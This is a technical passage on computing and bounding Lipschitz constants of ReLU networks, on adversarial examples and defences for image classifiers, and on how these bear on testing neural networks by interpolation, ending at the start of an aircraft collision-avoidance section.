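A ReLU network has one slope in each linear region, and its Lipschitz constant L is the largest of these slopes. If the formula in a region is a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, its slope under Euclidean distance is the square root of a₁² + … + aₙ². If distance means the largest change in any one input, the slope is |a₁| + … + |aₙ|. Both are easy to calculate for a single region, but a large network has too many regions to check one by one. Researchers therefore either prove that L can't exceed some number (a certified bound) or estimate L from the slopes at a sample of inputs. The basic guarantee needs a certified bound because it can fail if the value used for L is too small.

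### Multiplying the layers

The quickest certified bound to compute is the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can magnify a change in its input, so it depends on how distance is measured. For the tent network, the product was four times the true Lipschitz constant.

With more layers, the product can be far looser. Take a block of two units that computes

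ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This block outputs x for every input x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both of its layers have the weights 1 and −1. Under Euclidean distance, each layer has a norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Under the largest-change distance, the norms are 1 and 2, so the product is again 2. Ten of these blocks in a row still compute x, but the product of their layer norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

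The bound is loose because it allows for both units being on at once, and x and −x can't both be positive. A tiny change to the network would make the bound exact. If each block computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.001 − x) instead, both units are on between 0 and 0.001, where the slope is 2. An input just below 0.001 stays in that range through all ten blocks, so the slope of the whole chain reaches 1,024. The weights are the same in both networks, so any bound that ignores the added constants must be at least 1,024 for both. Even an exact L can greatly overstate how much the output changes, because the steep stretch is only about 0.000002 wide and the output changes by 0.002 across it.

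*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) uses a method called SeqLip to get an upper bound up to eight times smaller than the product of layer norms. For each pair of neighbouring layers, SeqLip searches for the on-off combination of the units between them that would let the largest change through. The bound was still extremely large for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and nobody knew whether AlexNet's true constant was close to it. SeqLip doesn't help with the ten blocks, because it includes the combination in which both units are on without checking whether any input produces it.

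SeqLip is also slow if it tries every combination, because each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests (*ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, 2025), it took under three seconds on networks with ten units per layer but failed to finish within ten minutes on any network with 20 or more. A search that skips some combinations is faster but can miss the worst one, so its result is not a certified bound.

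### Limiting the region

Fast-Lip, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives a certified bound on the network's slope within one part of the input space. It starts from the range of each input and calculates the range of every unit's weighted sum, layer by layer. A unit is certainly on if its whole range is positive and certainly off if its whole range is negative. The method then bounds the slope by allowing every other unit to be either on or off.

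For inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the first unit in the block is always on and the second is off, so Fast-Lip can find the correct slope of 1 for each of the ten blocks. For inputs between −1 and 1, either unit can be on or off, so the bound for one block returns to 2. The ranges also widen from layer to layer because the method does not track how the units depend on one another. It therefore works best on small regions and shallow networks.

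### Treating all the layers at once

Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. It gives a certified bound under Euclidean distance by considering all the layers together. Take any two inputs. Let Δx be the difference between them and Δy the difference between the network's outputs. For unit j, let Δvⱼ be the difference in its weighted sum and Δzⱼ the difference in its output. A ReLU unit's output never moves in the opposite direction to its weighted sum, and never moves further, so

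Δzⱼ(Δvⱼ − Δzⱼ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP searches for the smallest L, together with numbers λⱼ ≥ 0, such that

L²|Δx|² − |Δy|² ≥ Σⱼ λⱼ Δzⱼ(Δvⱼ − Δzⱼ)

for all differences that are consistent with the network's weights. The right-hand side is never negative, so |Δy| can't exceed L|Δx|. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem for which reliable software exists.

LipSDP accounts for the signs of the weights, which the product of norms ignores, but it doesn't help with the ten blocks either. It uses only the fact that a ReLU unit's slope lies between 0 and 1, which is also true of a unit that outputs its weighted sum unchanged. With such units, each block would compute x − (−x) = 2x, and the chain of ten would have a slope of 1,024. LipSDP's bound must also hold for that chain, so it can't be lower than 1,024.

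### Sampling slopes

Backpropagation can calculate the slope at a given input quickly, even in a very large network. An obvious way to estimate L is to calculate the slope at many random inputs and take the largest result. L is at least this large, because the network has that slope at one of the sampled inputs. The estimate is too low unless a sample happens to land in the steepest region.

An exception occurs exactly at a bend, where software has to choose a slope by convention. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) give an example in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. The formula 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, but the library PyTorch calculates its slope at zero as 2. The exception is minor because random samples almost never land exactly on a bend.

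Underestimating the Lipschitz constant is dangerous. If the true constant is 400 and the largest sampled slope is 4, a tester will space the tests 100 times too widely and conclude that the system is safe. Random sampling can cause this error by missing a steep region. Suppose a network with ten inputs is flat except in a box that covers a tenth of each input's range. The box fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the input space, so a million random samples have about one chance in 10,000 of hitting it.

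CLEVER, the method in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), tries to correct the underestimate with extreme-value statistics. It draws batches of random inputs around a chosen input and keeps the largest slope from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to describe the largest values in repeated samples, to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper limit, which CLEVER uses as its estimate of L. For a classifier, CLEVER measures the slope of the gap between the winning score and a rival score. Dividing the gap at the chosen input by the estimated L gives the distance within which the answer should stay the same.

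CLEVER needs only slopes at sampled inputs, so it can handle networks too large for most certified methods. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran it on a 121-layer classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. But the extrapolation assumes that the sampled slopes carry information about the steepest ones. In the network with the small steep box, nearly every batch maximum would be zero, and a curve fitted to zeros would not reveal the slope of 400. CLEVER therefore gives only an estimate, which can be too high or too low.

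### Why the exact value is hard to compute

The slope for a given activation pattern is easy to calculate, but it is hard to find which pattern has the steepest slope among those that some input produces. N units have up to 2ᴺ patterns, and a unit's effect on the slope depends on which others are on, so choosing the best state for each unit separately doesn't work. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast method that works for every network, just as they don't for counting linear regions.

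Jordan and Dimakis prove that even a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant is hard to guarantee. They relate the problem to finding the largest group of people at a party in which no two know each other, which is very hard to approximate. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Under that assumption, no fast algorithm can always get within a fixed factor of the true constant, and the factor it can guarantee must grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. The result is about the worst networks, so it doesn't establish how well a method does on the networks people train.

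Their exact method, LipMIP, uses mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It gives each unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and uses linear inequalities to link that variable to the unit's weighted sum. Backpropagation multiplies the weights by these zeros and ones, so the slope can be written in terms of them. A solver then searches for the largest slope, discarding groups of on/off combinations once it can show that none gives a larger slope than the best found so far. If the user stops the solver early, it still returns a certified upper bound. Allowing the variables to take fractional values gives a faster but looser bound, LipLP.

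LipMIP is exact only if the boundaries of different units don't coincide in certain ways. The original block breaks this condition because both of its units switch at zero. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such networks are vanishingly rare among possible choices of weights and constants, so the condition matters little in practice.

It is sometimes possible to confirm that an easier-to-compute bound is exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use a semidefinite program to calculate an upper bound near a chosen input, then test whether it equals the true constant. The programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLU units, so the researchers first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near that input.

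### How accurate the methods are

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the other methods' errors. They trained small networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with 784 pixel inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and measured L where each pixel may change by at most 0.1. They also trained networks with ten inputs and 70 hidden units on artificial data, and measured L over the whole unit cube. The table gives each method's result divided by the true constant, and its average time on the digit networks.

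| Method | What it gives | Digits | Artificial data | Time (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Certified bound | 3.13 | 10.97 | under 0.001 s |
| Fast-Lip | Certified bound | 1.63 | 4.88 | 0.002 s |
| SeqLip, fast search | Estimate | 2.20 | 1.99 | 0.02 s |
| LipLP | Certified bound | 1.39 | 4.62 | 0.2 s |
| Largest sampled slope | Lower bound | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.3 s |
| LipSDP | Certified bound | 2.14 | 1.39 | 21 s |
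| CLEVER | Estimate | 0.63 | 1.28 | 21 s |
| LipMIP | Exact value | 1 | 1 | 69 s |

The best certified bound in each column is only 39% too high, but it comes from a different method each time. LipLP and Fast-Lip do well on the digits because they consider only a small region, whereas LipSDP covers the whole input space. On the artificial data the region is large, and LipSDP's bound is much tighter than theirs. CLEVER's estimate is 37% too low on one task and 28% too high on the other, so a tester can't correct it by applying a fixed safety factor.

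These networks are tiny, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect LipMIP to work on networks as large as modern image classifiers. They also found that the other methods' errors grew during training, so a method that is accurate on a network with random weights may be less accurate on a trained one.

### Larger networks

LipSDP becomes slow on deep networks because its semidefinite program includes every unit. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, replaces that program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the depth. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small program with a formula, which makes it almost instantaneous but loosens the bounds.

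ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines this approach with the idea behind Fast-Lip. The user chooses the centre and radius of a region. At each layer, the method bounds how far each unit's weighted sum can move within that region. This narrows the range of slopes the unit can have, and the method uses the narrower range when it moves on to the next layer. Xu and Sivaranjani offer three versions, of which one is the most accurate, one is faster, and one is "closed-form", meaning that it uses only formulas.

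They compared these with other methods on networks with random weights, five inputs and two outputs, using a region of radius 1. All the methods in the table give certified bounds. The first three networks use ReLU units and the last two use a smoother unit called ELU.

| Layers × units per layer | Product of layer norms | LipSDP | ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate | ECLipsE-Gen-Local, closed-form |
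|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 60 | 2.6 | 0.45 (4 s) | 0.24 (6 s) | 0.63 (0.04 s) |
| 20 × 60 | 2,694 | 1.6 (211 s) | 3.8 (55 s) | 23 (0.3 s) |
| 25 × 60 | 106,596 | 7.9 (417 s) | 0.002 (36 s) | 206 (0.3 s) |
| 60 × 120 | 290 billion | 360 (1,395 s) | 0.00000009 (928 s) | 116,706 (3 s) |
| 70 × 120 | 800 trillion | 32,328 (1,604 s) | 4,764 (1,431 s) | 28 million (3 s) |

A laptop produced all of these figures. For the two largest networks, Xu and Sivaranjani had to run LipSDP on groups of ten layers and multiply the results, which loosens the bound. The largest network has about 8,400 units, well over 100 times as many as the networks LipMIP handled.

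The tiny values come from networks that are almost constant in the chosen region, and such networks would be useless for most tasks. In the 20-layer network, the local method gave a looser bound than LipSDP, even though it covered only a small region. In the 70-layer network, its bound was nearly seven times tighter, but a bound of 4,764 still allows a very steep slope, and nobody knows how far below it the true constant is.

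The bound depends heavily on the radius. For a five-layer network with 128 units per layer, the most accurate version gave a bound of 12.2 at radius 5, 9.2 at radius 1 and 0.95 at radius 1/25. At radius 1/625 the bound was 0.235, which matches the slope at the centre to three decimal places. That slope is a lower limit on the constant, so the bound can't be improved at that radius. For a 30-layer network, the bound fell from about 85,000 at radius 1/5 to 0.009 at radius 1/25. The bound is so sensitive to the radius because an undecided unit in an early layer widens the ranges in every later layer.

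Newer work has mostly improved the fast versions. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives several formulas to replace the one in ECLipsE-Fast. These often give tighter bounds with a similar amount of computation, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper also describes EP-LipSDP, a 2024 method that can reach the same bound as LipSDP with much less memory.

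Wang and colleagues study networks that control a machine, where the network's output affects its next input. The simplest stability test combines the network's L with a similar constant for the machine. This test has the same weakness as multiplying layer norms, since the changes the network magnifies most may not be the ones the machine magnifies most. Wang and colleagues' method keeps more information about how the two interact, yet the size of its main calculation depends only on the machine and the network's last two layers, however deep the network is.

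### From a slope to a number of tests

Armstrong's 1992 network, which passes at every whole number but dips to −40 in between, has a maximum slope of 400. Suppose its outputs at the test points are close to zero and any output above 1 or below −1 is a failure. The margin is then about 1, and the basic guarantee requires 400 × r to be less than 1, so every input must be within 0.0025 of a test. The tests must therefore be less than 0.005 apart, or about 200 tests per unit of input.

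If there are ten inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and distance is measured by the largest change in any input, a grid that fine has 200¹⁰ points, or about 10²³. At a billion tests per second, testing every point would take more than three million years. If the constant were 40, the grid would need about 10¹³ tests, which would take under three hours, and if it were 4, the grid would need only 1,024.

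A loose bound therefore requires many more tests. On Jordan and Dimakis's ten-input networks, the LipSDP bound is 1.39 times the true constant, which multiplies the number of tests by 27. The product of layer norms is 10.97 times the true constant, which multiplies the number by about 25 billion.

Using local Lipschitz constants reduces the number of tests, but the steepest regions still require most of them. If the slope is 400 in only 1% of the input space, that 1% needs about 10²¹ tests. With 784 pixels, testing even two values per pixel takes about 10²³⁶ tests. For images, a Lipschitz bound can therefore certify small neighbourhoods around tested inputs but can't cover the whole space, unless the network's output changes so little that a few tests would be enough.

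In August 1992, participants in the Usenet discussion considered whether buyers of neural networks should insist on a Lipschitz condition. Thomas Breuel objected that this would not be enough, because in many cases the number of training examples needed to find a good approximation is provably too large. Armstrong agreed and extended the point to test data, writing that if the data were very sparse, the constant would have to be infinitesimally small. He also expected bounds calculated from the weights to be too large, because they would have to use the weights' absolute values and pessimistic estimates of each sigmoid's slope.

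Later methods largely answer the objection about calculation. Armstrong's own network is an easy case. Its input weights are 40 and −40, a sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, and its output weights are both 40, so the product is 40 × 1/4 × (40 + 40) = 800, only twice the true constant. LipSDP lowers the bound to 400 because it keeps the signs of the weights. One unit's output rises with x while the other's falls, so their effects on the slope partly cancel. The improvement is far larger in deep networks, and LipSDP reduced the bound for one with 25 layers from 106,596 to 7.9. Local methods also replace the pessimistic estimate of each unit's slope with the range it can have in a small region.

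Breuel's objection holds even if L is known exactly, because knowing L doesn't make the data any denser. The example needs 10²³ tests because the true slope is 400, so a tighter bound wouldn't reduce that number. The remaining option is to make the network less steep.

### Training for a small constant

The strictest way to do this is to limit every layer's norm to 1, so that the product, and hence L, can't exceed 1. Spectral normalization does this by dividing each layer's weights by the layer's norm. The layer's largest magnification is then 1, but the layer may shrink changes in other directions. If each of ten layers shrinks a change by a factor of 0.9, only 35% of it reaches the output, and the scores for different classes end up close together.

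Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every Euclidean distance. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe several ways to turn ordinary weights W into orthogonal ones. The simplest version of one of them, Björck orthogonalization, repeatedly replaces W with

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. For a single weight of 0.8, the first step gives 0.944 and the second 0.995, and further steps approach 1. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the network through it.

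For classifiers, the benefit is a certified radius, the safe distance calculated earlier from the gap between the two highest scores. If L limits how fast the whole list of scores can change under Euclidean distance, the radius is the gap divided by (√2 × L) instead of 2L. *LiST* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen size. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true resistance to small changes, while accuracy under simulated attacks is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where those attacks failed.

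Fixing L at 1 is partly a choice of units. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes L and the gaps ten times larger but leaves the certified radius unchanged, because the radius depends on the ratio of the gaps to L.

The constraint can reduce ordinary accuracy, partly because it limits the product of the layer norms, which can be larger than the true constant. The block ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a true constant of 1, but its layer norms multiply to 2, so the constraint forces it to output x/2. Ten such blocks would output x/1,024. A network can compute x in other ways, but the constraint also rules out many useful weight settings whose true constant is within the limit. Accuracy can also fall because some correct answers change abruptly. If two very similar images belong to different classes, a network with a small constant can classify both correctly only if it gives the two classes nearly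 tied scores on each image.

A gentler approach is to penalize steep slopes during training and calculate a certified bound afterwards. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two networks with three hidden layers of 128 units each on MNIST digits, one in the usual way and one with this penalty. Around 20 test images, the certified Lipschitz constants within a radius of 1/256 were between 15 and 21 for the ordinary network and between 5 and 10 for the penalized one. Under simulated attacks of size 1/2, the ordinary network failed on 9.65% of test images and the penalized one on 4.25%.

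Both networks classified at least 98% of unaltered test images correctly, but training stopped as soon as a network reached 98%, so this doesn't show that the penalty didn't reduce accuracy. MNIST is also an easy task, and almost any reasonable network does well on it.

The certified radii of the penalized network were small. Eighteen of the 20 images had a radius of at least 1/128, seven had at least 1/64 and none had 1/32. The average was 0.012, about six times what the product of layer norms could certify. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, a radius of 0.012 covers changing nine pixels by one step each. Changing one pixel from black to white moves an image a distance of 1, about 80 times the average radius. The attacks seldom succeeded even at a distance of 1/2, so the network may be much more stable than the proof can establish.

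The choice of penalty also affects L. In an experiment on artificial data, Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to track the true constant during training. It rose under every training method they tried. Weight decay, which Fahlman had recommended in 1992 to keep networks smooth, left the constant higher than no penalty at all. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from examples altered to make it fail, was the most effective at limiting the rise. This was one small experiment, but it shows that smaller weights don't guarantee a smaller L.

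## What measurements of smoothness show about trained networks

Certified bounds limit how steep a network can be, but for large networks they are often too loose to show the actual steepness. Researchers have therefore measured the slopes of trained networks directly, mostly at training and test images and at points between them. They call a network smooth if its slopes are gentle, even if its graph has corners.

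### Near the training data and away from it

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, studied classifiers that give each class a score and convert the scores into probabilities. To measure sensitivity at an input, they squared the slope of every probability with respect to every input number, added the squares and took the square root. The result is called the Jacobian norm. If every input number receives independent random noise with a small standard deviation σ, then

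expected squared change in the probabilities ≈ σ² × (Jacobian norm)².

They also counted how many units switched on or off along a path, which shows how often the linear region changes.

They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST digits 128 times and averaged both measurements along three kinds of ellipse through the input space. One was random and almost certainly passed nowhere near a real digit. Another passed through three training images of different digits, and the last through three training images of the same digit. Sensitivity was roughly constant along the random ellipse. Along the other two, it dropped sharply near each training image and rose again between them, with a larger rise between different digits than between images of the same digit. The number of switching units followed the same pattern.

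So these networks were smoothest near their training inputs and less smooth between them, where a tester needs to interpolate. This may matter less than it seems, because a blend of a 3 and an 8 seldom looks like any digit, and a network in use would rarely receive one.

Novak and colleagues compared thousands of networks that fitted their training data perfectly but differed in size and training method. Networks that were less sensitive at test images tended to lose less accuracy between the training set and the test set. Training on random labels raised sensitivity, and training on shifted and flipped copies of the images lowered it. The number of switching units did not predict accuracy when the networks differed in size, since a larger network has more units to switch.

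Sensitivity was a poorer guide to individual images. The network misclassified most of the images with the highest sensitivity, but it also misclassified some whose sensitivity was many orders of magnitude lower than that of correctly classified ones. Novak and colleagues' analysis explains this. The slope of the probability p that the network gives the correct class is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999 or 0.001. When the network is confident, its probabilities therefore barely change with the input, whether it is right or wrong, though the scores used to compute them may still change steeply.

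### How slopes change with training and size

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the slopes of the scores themselves at the training inputs. The largest of these slopes is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST1D, a small artificial dataset with 40 numbers per input, the largest slope grew 63-fold during training with 256 hidden units and 40-fold with 65,536.

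Part of this growth may be a change of scale, because the usual training method for classifiers rewards ever larger scores, which increases both the slopes and the gaps between scores. But the slopes also rose when Khromov and Singh trained networks with squared error, which gives each output a fixed target. These networks started out smooth, as DeMers had said of networks in 1992, but training made them much steeper.

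Network size has a less obvious effect. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small colour photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers. The table gives results from one training run at each width. The last two columns are for images they altered to make the network fail.

| Width | Largest slope at training images | Largest slope at altered images | Largest change in scores ÷ distance moved |
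|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

Among these widths, the slope peaks at 10, close to the size at which the network has as many adjustable weights as there are training images (50,000). By width 40, it has fallen by a factor of seven. Novak and colleagues suggest this happens because a network only just large enough to fit its data has few ways to do so and may need extreme weights, while a larger one has many ways, including some with less extreme weights. Fahlman made the same prediction in 1992 about adding hidden units.

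In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found the same rise and fall in the average slope at training images for convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches).

However, a smooth network can still give wrong answers. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) gave a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and measured how sharply the network's error changed along paths from each training image through increasingly altered versions of it. The error changed sharply around the training images in networks just large enough to fit every label, but it barely changed in the largest networks, even around the images with wrong labels. A large network that has learned to label a photograph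 of a cat as a truck will therefore predictably give slightly altered versions of the photograph the same wrong label.

All these slopes are far below the simplest certified bound, the product of the layer norms. For ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, that bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest slope Khromov and Singh measured. They looked for steeper places in the smaller ResNet18 by averaging pairs of the 1,000 training images with the largest slopes. The slopes at these midpoints were higher, but by less than a factor of two.

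Because the network had only two inputs, the researchers could check a whole square of input values densely. The largest slope at a million points in the square was 144, compared with 136 at the 45 training points and a certified bound of 389. The steepest places were near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. This is good evidence that the slopes near ordinary data are much closer to the measured values than to the bound. But an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers, far too many for such a dense check.

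### How small changes add up

Adversarial examples show how much a network's answer can change even without unusually steep regions. The basic mechanism is easiest to see with a score that is a weighted sum of its inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

A linear model that takes a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who may change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, can raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Each change adds about 0.0031 to the score, and all 3,072 together add about 9.6.

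If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by 0.0031 × √3,072, or about 0.17. The chosen change moves the score 55 times as far without altering any input by more. With n inputs and weights of equal size, the ratio is √n, so for an ImageNet photograph it would be about 388.

A ReLU network is a weighted sum only within one linear region, and an attack may cross many regions. Attack programs therefore use backpropagation to find the slopes, take a small step and repeat. Khromov and Singh's table suggests that treating the network as a single weighted sum is still roughly right. The largest slope is almost the same at the altered images as at the original ones. At width 40, the scores changed by as much as 87 per unit of distance, not far below the largest slope of 106. The attack succeeded by moving the images in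 a well-chosen direction through regions with ordinary slopes.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a standard image classifier, WideResNet-28-10, that was right on 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of attack programs, and allowed it to change each colour value by up to 8/255. They credit the linear explanation of such errors to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), but they list several others and consider the cause unsettled.

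### Attacks and defences in 2026

Defences have improved, but attackers still often succeed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 defended classifiers, all using adversarial training, from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. The table gives averages for three of the leaderboard's four tests. The last column compares each defended network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

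| Images | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. An attacker can therefore make it misclassify about one in five of the images it had classified correctly. The best undefended network reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

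Many other defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts three reviews in which researchers broke all ten detection methods, seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and all thirteen later defences. Adversarial training has remained effective, but it takes a lot of computation for large networks and does not protect against kinds of alteration left out of the training. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This answer provably stays the same for changes to the input up to a certain size, but that size is typically smaller than a change people would notice.

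Penalizing steep slopes also helps, at least on an easy task. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST network this way, and it failed less often than their ordinary network at every attack size they tried.

Salvatore and colleagues tested networks far from the data. They started with images of random noise and adjusted them along the network's gradients until it classified them as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. For the undefended classifier, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those for which these images varied in fewer dimensions resisted attacks better. Even the most robust network confidently classified a vast range of images that no person would recognize.

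### Why random tests and attacks disagree

A random perturbation test measures how much the output typically changes, whereas an attack searches for the largest change. In the weighted-sum example, a tester who tried random changes would see the score move by about 0.17 and might conclude that it was stable. A random change would have less than one chance in 50 million of raising the score by a tenth of what the attacker achieved, so running more random tests is a very poor substitute for following the slopes. Gamba and colleagues say that their 2022 measurements were also unlikely to hit adversarial directions.

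An average over many inputs similarly hides extremes. Khromov and Singh found that the largest slope in a random sample of 50,000 ImageNet images was, on average, 21% below the largest in the full training set. With 400,000 images, it was still 6% below. As a sample grows, the average stabilizes, but the largest value keeps rising because the sample includes rarer inputs.

The average slope and the Lipschitz constant are easy to confuse because researchers use both to describe smoothness. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of heavily compressed language models, describes the average slope as a practical estimate of the Lipschitz constant but acknowledges that it doesn't strictly meet the definition. The average is reasonable for comparing two networks, but it can't serve as L in the basic guarantee.

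### Whether new inputs lie between old ones

Interpolation also assumes that new inputs fall between old ones in some useful sense. A common definition counts an input as between others if it lies inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For points on a flat sheet, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies inside the convex hull of the training data. Their argument also applies to the convex hull of a set of test points.

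*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. The outermost 1% of a disc's radius contains 2% of its area. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% contains 63% of the volume, and in 3,072 dimensions it contains practically all of it. New points nearly always fall in this outer shell, and the hull of a limited number of points covers very little of it.

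Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is smaller. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and for 3,072 dimensions it has 459 digits.

Photographs don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked real images. They used a trained ResNet18 to convert each ImageNet photograph into 512 features and picked some of the features at random. The hull of the training images contained 90% of the test images with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that every test image falls outside the training hull, but calls the extent of this "significant yet limited".

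The number of points needed for the hull to enclose new ones depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole surface on which the data lie. Balestriero and colleagues argue that this dimension can be high even when the surface's own dimension is low, because the surface can curve through many dimensions. Photographs of cats, for example, might vary in only about 20 ways but form a surface that curves through many more of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. When the researchers tested a one-dimensional path that bent through more and more dimensions, the number of points needed still grew exponentially.

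Their reply is correct, but a tester doesn't need new inputs to be inside the hull, because the basic guarantee depends on their distance from the nearest test. Suppose all the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and a tester has tried 1,000 evenly spaced points on it. Every other point on the circle is outside the hull of the tests, because the straight edges of the hull cut inside the curve. But every point on the circle is within about 0.003 of a test, so if L is 10, its output is within about 0.03 of the output at that test.

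A low-dimensional surface therefore makes testing easier, though not easy enough for images. Even with 20 dimensions, a grid with ten values per dimension would need 10²⁰ tests. The tests would also cover only inputs on or near the surface, and an adversarial change can move an image off it.

### Whether a network could be both smooth and accurate

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) found that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both smooth and accurate. Accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require vulnerability to adversarial examples. For some other problems, such as the knapsack problem, the correct answer changes too abruptly for any smooth function to give it.

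Their proof for two classes is simple. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For an image x, let d₊ be its distance from the nearest image in the positive class and d₋ its distance from the nearest in the negative class. Define

f(x) = (d₋ − d₊)/2r

and choose the positive class when f is above zero. Moving x by some distance changes d₋ and d₊ by at most that distance each, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. If x is less than r from a positive image, it must be more than r from every negative one, so f is positive and the answer is correct. No change smaller than r can fool this classifier.

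However, calculating f requires every image in each class, including those the classifier has not seen. A function calculated from only the training images is just as smooth, but the training image nearest to a new photograph may belong to the wrong class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) identifies the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that also work on new images. Adversarial examples in these datasets therefore result from how current methods train on limited data, and better methods could in principle remove them.

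### What an average slope can support

A tester can use the average squared change in a network's output to limit how often noise could cause a failure. Suppose the tester adds random noise to inputs drawn from the operational profile and finds that this average is s². The share of cases in which the output changes by m or more can't exceed s²/m², because a larger share would push the average above s². If s is 0.02 and every input has a margin of more than 0.2, this noise causes a failure in at most 1% of cases. The tester needs enough samples to estimate the average reliably, which is easier when the outputs are probabilities than when they are scores that can occasionally be very large.

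A smoother network has a smaller s, so the measurements by Novak, Gamba, Khromov and their colleagues are reassuring about random disturbances such as sensor noise. They don't support an interpolation claim about a particular untested input, because that input may be among the 1%.

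## One task as a lookup table and as a network: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its developers built a prototype as a large table of numbers, and researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table. The table and the networks give nearly the same advice, which allows a direct comparison of conventional software with neural networks.

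### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

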